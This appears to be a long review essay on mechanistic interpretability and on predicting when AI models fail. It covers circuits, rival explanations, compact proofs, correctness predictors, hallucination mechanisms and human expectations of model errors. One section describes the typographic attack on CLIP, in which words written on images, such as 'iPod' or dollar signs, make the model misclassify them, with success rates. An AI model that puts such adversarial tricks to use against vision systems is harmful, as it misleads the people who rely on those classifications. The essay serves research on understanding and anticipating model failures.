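This greatly limits what an analyst can infer from a single circuit. Suppose a model has one fix for adding numbers below 100, another for round numbers and several more for other cases. The analyst studies sums of small numbers, finds a circuit and confirms it by ablation. Her account of the circuit may be entirely correct, but it gives her no reason to think the model will use that circuit for 340 + 275. In the modular-addition network, by contrast, learning how the finished circuit adds one pair tells her how it adds the rest. With a patchwork, she also needs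 to know how many other fixes there are and which inputs each one covers. The model will probably fail most often on inputs that no fix covers, or where two fixes conflict.

Freeborn describes a tendency that has exceptions. One of his own counterexamples is a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet formed an internal representation of the board. The evidence about arithmetic is also mixed. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single mechanism for sums and for counting months, which doesn't fit well with the bag of heuristics. An analyst shouldn't assume that a network has learned either a general rule or a patchwork.

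### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation rule out all but one explanation. They used networks so small that they could check every candidate. In a network that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a combination of logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started with algorithms for XOR, looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps, and found 159 matches. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network.

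One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. Knowing the weights exactly does not settle which activations count as "on". The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0 counts, and AND if only an activation above 1 does.

Different algorithms can also give the same output for every input. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1, then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case. The two algorithms behave differently only if a part fails. If the first lost the step that detects two 1s, it would output 1 when both inputs are 1, while the second has no such step. This difference matters to someone who has to repair the network, but not to someone who only uses it.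 Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found several circuits for one task in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The model had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched for others while penalising reuse of its connections. Two of their circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either. Each circuit got every sentence right when the researchers set all other connections to zero.

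Deleting either circuit, however, left the rest of the model only about 46 per cent correct, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This is surprising because deleting the first circuit leaves more than 90 per cent of the second in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or perhaps the second circuit works alone but not when it also receives signals from the rest of the model. Either way, a circuit's ability to do a task in isolation does not show that it does the task when the whole model is running. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a circuit as one of many valid ways the model can do the task, not as *the* mechanism.

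A possible reply is that different circuits are sometimes different diagrams of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this for a copying task in which a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C again has to output D. (Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.) They changed only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and had different connections. But circuits extracted with one kind of token also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them.

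This is a good reply to anyone who treats every different diagram as a different mechanism, but it only partly answers Chen and colleagues, whose two circuits had almost no core in common. Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. Many researchers keep every connection that leaves the chosen components, instead of only those in the diagram, and this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to extract a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Analysts can partly guard against this by extracting a circuit several times and trusting only the connections that recur.

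### Choosing between rival explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two teams explained the same model by mechanisms that cannot both be right. They propose to settle such cases by "explanatory virtues", qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. A fruitful explanation gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they devised it, which can include data that researchers collected in the hope of refuting it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

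log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data already observed.

Under the formula, a longer exception must improve the predictions more to be worth adding. Suppose the analyst's account of the bracket circuit gives even odds for the outcome on some lists, and she adds an exception that predicts all of those outcomes correctly. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, it must make the data more than 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as probable to be worth adding. Each correct prediction doubles the probability, so the exception has to cover more than 20 lists. If she made it up to explain a single failure, it would only double the probability, which is far too little to justify adding it.

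Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits highly for accuracy and falsifiability, but poorly for fruitfulness and for connecting one behaviour with another. They rate compact proofs more highly. In this method, researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the model. Running the model on every input would prove the exact figure but take far too long. A good explanation makes the proof much shorter without lowering the guaranteed figure by much. Such guarantees would be valuable to someone who wants to know how often a model will fail, but nobody yet knows how to get useful ones for much larger models.

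The virtues don't obviously help researchers choose between Chen and colleagues' two circuits, which are equally accurate and almost equally simple. Fruitfulness might help if researchers tested both circuits on new kinds of sentence, such as ones with three names, and compared the results with what the whole model does.

### Explanations too large to hold

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the broader objection that explaining an AI model by its smallest parts is as misguided as forecasting the weather by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. They argue that nobody would have needed such a large model if a paragraph could capture what it does. A shorter explanation might preserve the main patterns,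 but it would lose the rare edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also think the field has a poor record. One method for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network produced almost the same pictures after researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A team at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task, and found that the parts they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating activations into concepts, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. The decision was part of a wider move towards judging such tools by their practical use.

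Christopher Potts replies to sceptics of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He is right that researchers have unusually good access to networks. But people designed the training rather than the structure it produced, so having built the network helps less than he suggests.

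The argument about terabytes seems right for whole models, but it is weaker against explanations of single behaviours. Nobody can keep a city's whole electricity grid in mind, yet engineers understand it well enough by consulting diagrams of its parts. Short explanations can also reveal edge cases. The diagram of the bracket circuit has only four connections, but it pointed to the trouble with very long lists. Hendrycks and Hiscott have good reason to expect failures from outside the mechanism that a short explanation describes, but this does not show that short explanations reveal no failures at all.

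### Training networks to come apart

Researchers can try to train networks whose parts are easier to explain separately than those of ordinary networks. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in their models to zero. The circuits for 20 simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The researchers needed only about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely. But their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones. They also admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about those tasks.

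They therefore hope to use sparse models to understand ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. To change the ordinary model's closing quotation mark, they found an activation in the sparse model that represented the type of mark, altered it, and translated the alteration into the ordinary model. A second experiment used the same method on whether a line of code should end in a colon, but the effect was weaker.

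Later work tries to make sparse models easier to read or cheaper to train. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can explain single weights without choosing a behaviour first. If they can, they might find circuits for behaviours that nobody had thought to study. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once and reports that most neurons then respond to a single concept. The results also suggest that making a model moderately wider can compensate for extreme sparsity, which would make the method cheaper if it held for large models.

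Another approach is to design the network with separate parts. Many language models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a few of their many smaller networks, called experts. But as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, designers usually set up this routing to spread the work evenly, not to give each expert a job that people would recognise. Some recent designs try to do both.

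### Foreseeing failures with a partial account

An incomplete account of a model can be quite useful for predicting failures. A single defective part, such as the averaging step in the bracket circuit, may be enough to predict one, but an analyst can't conclude from the string-closing circuit alone that the code model will always close strings correctly. A predicted failure still needs checking on the full model, because another route through the network might compensate for the defect.

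Rival circuits are less of a problem for predicting a model's failures than for explaining how it works. If all the candidate circuits imply that the model will fail on some input, the analyst has a fairly good reason to expect that failure. If they disagree, that input is worth testing, because the result will rule out some of them.

He can also check whether his account applies to a new input by running the model on it twice, first with the circuit intact and then with it deleted. If the output stays the same, something else can produce it, and he should not rely on what he knows about the circuit for that input. The output may still be correct, and he will sometimes be more cautious than he needs to be. The bank's loan officer couldn't run this check when the graduates arrived, because her two rules didn't correspond to any part of the network that she could switch off.

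## Predicting failures from a known mechanism

Running a model with and without a circuit can show whether an account of the circuit applies to a given input. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a related check to predict whether the model's answer is right. They also compared it with methods that ignore mechanisms, which makes their study an unusually direct test of whether knowing a mechanism helps predict failures.

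### Flagging wrong answers

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, five tasks. They then changed each task in two ways that left the correct method the same but made the model less accurate:

- **Prices.** The model says whether a price lies within a range. The changes were a different currency symbol and added typing errors.
- **Names.** The model says who receives something, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The changes were names in Chinese and a reworded question.
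- **Countries.** The model names the country a city is in. The changes were a prompt in Japanese and a prompt whose examples all came from one country, such as Suriname.
- **Exams.** The model answers multiple-choice questions. The changes were options labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B, and an extra option claiming that the correct answer was A.
- **Harry Potter.** The model has instructions to act as if it knew nothing about the books, so it fails if it identifies a passage from them. The changes were longer passages and a reworded question.

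A correctness predictor scores each of the model's answers, and right answers should score higher than wrong ones. Huang and colleagues measured how well predictors do this by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

Two of the methods they compared require no knowledge of mechanisms. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The other uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and is trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Researchers usually read the activations at the last token of the prompt, simply because this tends to work.

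Their own main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an account of how the model solves the task. For prices, earlier research had found that the model checks whether the price is above the lower limit (P) and whether it is below the upper limit (Q), and says yes only if both are true. To find the activations that carry P and Q, the researchers swapped activations between pairs of runs and adjusted what they swapped until the answers changed as the account predicted. They found P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12.

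Suppose the model has seen only dollar prices in the researchers' checks, and now says that £7 does lie between £5 and £9. If it used its usual mechanism, it must have represented both P and Q as true. To test this for P, one can:

1. Take a dollar question that the model gets right, such as whether $3 lies between $4 and $8. Here P is false and Q is true, so the answer is no.
2. Run the model on this question again, but replace the activations that carry P with those from the pound question.
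3. See whether the answer changes to yes, as it should if the model represented P as true for the pound question.
4. Repeat this with other dollar questions and record how often the answer is the expected one.

The test for Q works the same way. If the answers often stay the same, the model probably did not reach its "yes" in the usual way, so that answer is suspect. "No" answers are harder to test because the model may skip Q after computing that P is false.

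The check is better at showing whether the mechanism ran than whether its input was correct. If the model misread £7 as £1, it would represent P as false and answer no, and swapping the activations would have the effect that answer implied. A tester could catch the error by working out from the question that P should be true, but then she would already know much of the right answer.

Value probing, the second method, takes less compute. A classifier learns from familiar questions to tell "P is true" from "P is false" using the activations that carry P. On a new question, the score is the classifier's confidence. If confidence is low, the activations probably lie between the two values, which may mean that the model's later steps could treat P as either true or false. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect for a model that rarely fails.

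The table compares the main methods on each familiar task and on one of its changed versions. Where the researchers tried several variants of the confidence score or of counterfactual simulation, it shows the best result.

| Task | Version | Confidence | Plain probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| | New currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
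| Names | Familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| | Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries | Familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| | Examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exams | Familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

On familiar questions, knowing the mechanism gave little advantage. The plain probe did better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks, and value probing usually did worse than both. Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders had also done worse than a simple baseline.

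Counterfactual simulation, which uses the mechanism, did best on eight of the ten changed versions of the questions, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Results varied widely, from a large gain on the new currency symbol to a loss on the longer Harry Potter passages, where the model's confidence was the better predictor. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the country the examples came from. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the confidence score to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

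Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing which activations to probe. When the researchers moved the plain probe to the activations that the mechanism uses, its score on Chinese names rose from 0.61 to 0.81. On exams and Harry Potter, the move made almost no difference because the relevant activations were already at the last token of the prompt, which researchers usually probe even without a theory of the mechanism.

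However, some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right. An analyst can therefore be right about a step in the mechanism and still learn little from it about when the model fails.

These scores also overstate how reliable the flags would be in practice, because half the answers in each test were wrong. With the new currency symbol, the model got 91 per cent of answers right. Suppose a predictor catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the right ones (invented but plausible figures). Out of 1,000 answers, it would catch 72 of the 90 wrong ones but also flag 182 right ones, so most flags would be false alarms.

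This is grade 2 anticipation because it flags a particular case as likely to fail. The method has to run the model on a question before it can judge the answer, and nobody used the two price checks to predict that a currency symbol would cause trouble. The researchers chose their changes from common stress tests for models. Someone could also use the finished predictor without knowing what P and Q are, as the bank's loan officer used her rules, though nobody could have built it without that knowledge.

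### A model that reads the label

Naming a kind of failure before anyone has seen it is grade 3. Kästner and Crook's main example of inferring a model's behaviour from its organisation was CLIP, an image model that can mistake an object for whatever is written on a label stuck to it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume, and to an image of the word "spider".

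If a written word activates the same neuron as the thing it names, adding the word to an image might make the model misclassify the image. The researchers tested this by printing a word eight times across a photograph. When they printed "iPod" over a photo of a meerkat, the model assigned a probability of 95.5 per cent to "iPod" and 0.2 per cent to "meerkat".

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* presents the attack as a consequence of the neurons, asking whether handwriting could fool the model "given how strongly these neurons react to text". But according to the paper's notes on who did what, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and proposed the attacks once the team had discovered that it used text to classify images. The discovery that preceded the attacks may therefore have been about the model's behaviour rather than its neurons.

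The choice of words gives better evidence that the neurons helped. The researchers looked for neurons that were sensitive to text and found that "trash" made the model label 95.4 per cent of images as waste containers, "meow" made it label 46.5 per cent as Siamese cats, and dollar signs made it label 36.4 per cent as piggy banks. They found other attacks, including "pizza" and "shark", by trying the names of the model's categories. "Shark" worked on 62.2 per cent of images, so searching without the neurons was also quite effective. But that search would have missed the dollar signs, because they are not the name of a category.

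Someone who knew how CLIP was trained might have predicted the general failure, that a misleading label would cause errors, without examining the model's internals. CLIP learned by matching images from the internet with their captions. A photograph of a shop sign or a book cover often has a caption that repeats the words in it, so reading those words helps match the two. A tester could also have discovered the failure by chance, since the attack, as OpenAI put it, "requires no more technology than pen and paper".

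The neurons were more useful for predicting the details. The researchers could not find any word in a non-Latin script whose meaning CLIP recognised, although it could tell Arabic writing from Chinese. This suggests that the Chinese word for pizza would make a much weaker attack than the English one. They also found a neuron for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism, and OpenAI hoped that finding such associations would help people prevent biased behaviour. But such a neuron is only a reason to look for biased behaviour, since the rest of the network may not use it harmfully.

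### Carrying the one

When an algorithm has a visible flaw, researchers can predict its failures more precisely. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes in pseudocode how a small network adds two numbers of, for example, five digits each. For each digit of the answer, the network adds the two digits in that column and works out whether to add a carried 1. It adds the 1 if the column to the right sums to 10 or more. It also adds the 1 if that column sums to 9 and the column to its right sums to 10 or more, because the carry then passes through the 9.

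To determine whether to carry into a column, the algorithm checks only the two columns to its right. In 55,555 + 44,445, the last column sums to 10 and every other column sums to 9, so the carry should pass all the way to the front and give 100,000. The algorithm carries correctly into the next two columns. Starting at the fourth column from the right, both columns it checks sum to 9, so it stops carrying and gives 99,000.

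We can also calculate how often this should happen. The error requires a column that sums to 10 or more, with the next two columns to its left each summing to 9. If the digits are random, a sum of 10 or more has a probability of 0.45 and a sum of 9 has a probability of 0.1, so the pattern has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. It can start in any of three columns of a five-digit sum, but never in two at once, so the algorithm should fail on 3 × 0.0045 = 1.35 per cent of sums, or about one in 74.

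A person who knew the algorithm could therefore name the kind of failure, say which sums it affects, and estimate how often it occurs, which covers all three grades. This is the best case for mechanistic prediction, and it depends on the network following the pseudocode exactly. Testing would also have found the problem. A schoolteacher would probably have tried a long row of nines first, and a thousand random sums should include 13 or 14 such errors.

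The prediction also does not automatically apply to other networks that add. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) traced carries in several later networks, for numbers of up to 13 digits. These networks did not share the two-column limit and passed a carry along several columns. When the researchers changed only the carry that decided a digit, that digit changed and the others did not.

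Large language models also make mistakes with carries, but the evidence about them is less clear. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model drops a carry or adds an extra one, its activations tend to lie close to the boundary between one digit and the next. Checking for this could help someone flag doubtful answers, but it would probably miss many errors of other kinds, which were scattered more widely.

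*AI-rithmetic* (2026) modelled carry errors without looking inside the AI models. It assumed that each difficult carry had the same small, independent chance of an error. If that chance is 2 per cent, a sum with 15 such carries has a 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 74 per cent, chance of avoiding them all. This simple assumption often matched the pattern of real mistakes. A person could use it to tell which sums were riskier by counting the difficult carries, without knowing how the AI adds.

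### A familiar name

Language models sometimes invent facts, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's inventions to a mechanism. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it declined to answer because it did not recognise the name. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it said basketball. They then compared the model's features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can match to a concept.

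Features for "can't answer" were active by default whenever a person asked the model something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppressed them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model stopped declining to answer and named a seemingly random sport.

The researchers used this account to explain an error they had already seen. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this kind of error a "misfire", in which the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person.

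Explaining a known error does not meet any of the three grades, but the account does support a prediction. If it is right, a model should be most likely to invent facts about people who are just famous enough to be familiar, rather than about obscure people, on whom it has the least information. Consistent with this, the model replied that it did not know when the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team who is less well known than Karpathy. Asking about hundreds of people of varying fame would test the prediction. An observant user who didn't know the mechanism might also find the pattern this way, but would have less reason to look for it.

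Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related patterns of activation for known and unknown names. By changing these patterns, they could make a model refuse to answer questions about known names or invent details about unknown ones. They found the patterns in a model before it was trained as a chatbot, but changing them also worked on the chatbot, which suggests that the later training reused an existing mechanism.

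Lindsey and colleagues think they found only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and other interventions worked only when they were far stronger than normal activations. Their tools gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic says that understanding even a short prompt takes a few hours of work, so the method is too slow for checking a chatbot's daily conversations.

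### Proving a minimum accuracy

Compact proofs use mechanistic knowledge to give guarantees about a model's performance across a whole set of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. On average the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. Proving this figure by trying every input took about 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetic operations, and that number rises steeply with longer inputs.

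In these networks, an attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, then copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so the researchers could expect errors when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one input in 8,000. Errors might also occur for an input such as 21, 20, 20, 20, where the margin between 21 and 20 should be narrow because the three 20s together get almost as much weight as the 21.

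Knowing the method shortens the proof because it shows which inputs one can treat together. Since order hardly matters, the proof can assume the worst possible order instead of trying each one. It also needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. This reduced the work by a factor of roughly four million, to about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, and the proof still guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

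Every proof of this kind must also assume that the parts left unexplained take the worst possible values, which an ordinary ablation does not. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points and ten unexplained parts can each change the lead by 0.3 in either direction (invented figures). In practice these changes would mostly cancel out, and the total change would usually be about 1. But if nobody knows how the parts combine, the proof has to allow for a total change of 3, which is enough to reverse the answer. It therefore cannot count the network's answer to that input as correct, even if the network never gets it wrong.

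These worst cases add up quickly. Proofs that relied on still more of the explanation needed only about 2<sup>21</sup> or 2<sup>22</sup> operations, but they guaranteed between 61 and 70 per cent accuracy. Some guaranteed almost nothing when they treated the unexplained parts more crudely. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. The gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy therefore partly measures what the researchers do not understand.

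Testing is a much better way to estimate a failure rate than this kind of proof. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would give the networks' accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, with no knowledge of how they work. A proof gives certainty, which a sample cannot, but its result, like any failure rate, holds only for one mix of inputs.

Proofs may be more useful for choosing between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned two rival accounts of the same kind of network into proofs. In one example, the proof based on the first account guaranteed 100 per cent accuracy, while the other gave no guarantee at all. The second account may still be true, but it left too much of the network unexplained to support a prediction.

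*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle for larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a more modest attempt to prove that a finding about one input also holds for all inputs within a small distance of it. A search of 450 cases in two small language models found no counterexample. An analyst could use such a proof to judge how far to trust a finding, but many of the changes that cause failures, such as a reworded question, may fall outside the area the proof covers.

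### Simplified accounts on unfamiliar inputs

Most mechanistic explanations rely on a simplified version of the network's activations, because there are too many numbers to study at once. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications remain accurate on new kinds of input. They trained models on artificial tasks, such as matching nested brackets, and on code completion. They then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by grouping similar activations or keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most.

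The simplified versions behaved much like the original models on familiar inputs, but less so on inputs that required generalisation. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original succeeded, so an analyst relying on it would have predicted failures that did not happen. In other cases the simplified version did better than the original, which is more dangerous because the analyst would have missed real failures.

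*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how this can happen. It describes a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature of its inputs. The two main directions of variation in its activations identified the easy feature perfectly but the hard feature no better than guessing. The researchers had to keep at least four directions to do better on the hard feature. If accuracy on the familiar inputs had depended only on the easy feature, an analyst could have discarded the hard one without noticing any loss.

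The bank's surrogate went wrong in a similar way when it left out debt, although the consultant who built it had never looked inside the network. Looking inside the network does not prevent the mistake if the analyst decides what to keep by checking familiar cases. Friedman and colleagues could detect it only because they could compare the simplified model with the original on unfamiliar cases.

Huang and colleagues partly avoid the problem, because they keep the original model and change only the activations that carry a particular step. But they also simplify when they search for those activations, by assuming that each step lies along straight directions. They acknowledge that the search may work less well where a model represents something in a more complicated way.

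## Predicting failures from experience and testing

Huang and colleagues could check a language model's activations because they had the model's file. Most people who rely on a model see only its answers. They may still become good at predicting its failures, as the code model's user seems to have done, or may only think they are.

### What people conclude from one answer

Nobody can try every question on a model, so a user has to generalise from the answers she has seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise her estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test sets, covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.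 The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements without naming any particular model.

In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those as the survey went on. As a result, the 19,000 judgements over-represent cases where people generalise.

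People's revisions to their estimates were fairly predictable. On 492 test pairs, BERT predicted them with an AUC-ROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right. BERT then stood in for people on 10,000 random pairs, where its average predicted chance of a revision was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. If a model got a basic question about colour right, people would probably not change their estimates of its ability in chemistry, but they probably would if it got the question wrong.

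These inferences are sensible for a person, since a student who can't answer a basic question is unlikely to answer an advanced one, but they are less reliable for language models. People who saw a model correctly track football players swapping positions thought it more likely to get an almost identical question right, but Llama-2 70B, Meta's large model from 2023, answered the first correctly and the second incorrectly.

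If people choose a model's tasks by such inferences, a more capable model can perform worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make mistakes in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A person works out what the first model can do and gives it only arithmetic, so it never fails. She then sees the second do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions. It fails the single-variable questions, a third of the total, although it can answer every question that the first model can.

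The evidence that real models behave like this is weaker than the example suggests. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's expectations, as simulated by BERT, matched the models' right and wrong answers. For someone willing to use a model whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. For someone who insisted on 99 per cent confidence, the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379.

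At that setting a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. On the questions each model failed, people had given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of answering correctly and Alpaca about 61 per cent. Sampling error might explain this small gap, since the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions. The scores are better evidence that people failed to foresee either model's errors than that they did worse with GPT-4. People also based these predictions on a single answer, which is much less evidence than a regular user has.

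Other experiments support the idea that people expect AI to resemble them. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that when an AI fails a task that humans find easy, people treat the failure as strong evidence about its overall performance, though it need not be. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf, and their predictions were on average closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a related trap called "potemkin understanding". A model may define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one, so a tester who asked only for the definition would expect too much of the model.

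A more recent experiment suggests that this matters less when the pattern of errors is simple. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults how an AI tool did on ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

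The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more. They suggest this didn't happen because both patterns were equally easy to notice. People can easily predict what a calculator can do, even though it is also very unlike a person, being excellent at arithmetic and useless at conversation. However, the bids measure only how far people were willing to rely on the tool, not whether they could have predicted which diagrams it would get wrong.

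### Whether errors fall where people expect them

A new user's experience of what people find hard is only a partial guide to where a model will fail. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* describes a study in Nature in which Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models. The models were less accurate on tasks that people considered difficult, but no tasks were so easy that the models always got them right. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks, which contradicted Sutskever's 2022 prediction that the mismatch between what people find hard and what models get wrong might diminish over time. The researchers concluded that there was no "safe zone" in which a user could stop checking.

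Results since then vary greatly by subject. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared models' accuracy on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, which hundreds of thousands of students take, with the percentage of students who got each question wrong. This percentage explained 27 per cent of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when they answered immediately, and 18 per cent when they could reason at length first. The number of points examiners assigned to each question explained only 15 and 5 per cent. Students' results therefore predicted the models' accuracy better than the examiners' judgement did, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

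Averages over many models can also hide large differences between them. Park and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both get seven out of ten questions right. One misses the questions that students find hardest, while the other misses some that students find easy. A teacher could predict many of the first model's errors from her experience with students, but that experience would mislead her about the second. Some models got easier questions wrong because they reasoned for longer and abandoned a correct answer.

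The match was closer in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested the ability to infer the most plausible explanation for something. People were right 85 per cent of the time on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right, but only 49 per cent of the time, about chance, on questions that at least three quarters got wrong. Someone who didn't use a model for questions she found confusing would have avoided many of its errors.

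The same policy would work badly for word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words, including "data" and "papa", that more than 80 per cent of people found but models missed more than 92 per cent of the time, although the models clearly knew them. By contrast, *The Shared Word* (2026), which used Dutch puzzles, found that a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had missed. The researchers inspected these puzzles and could not find a single cause.

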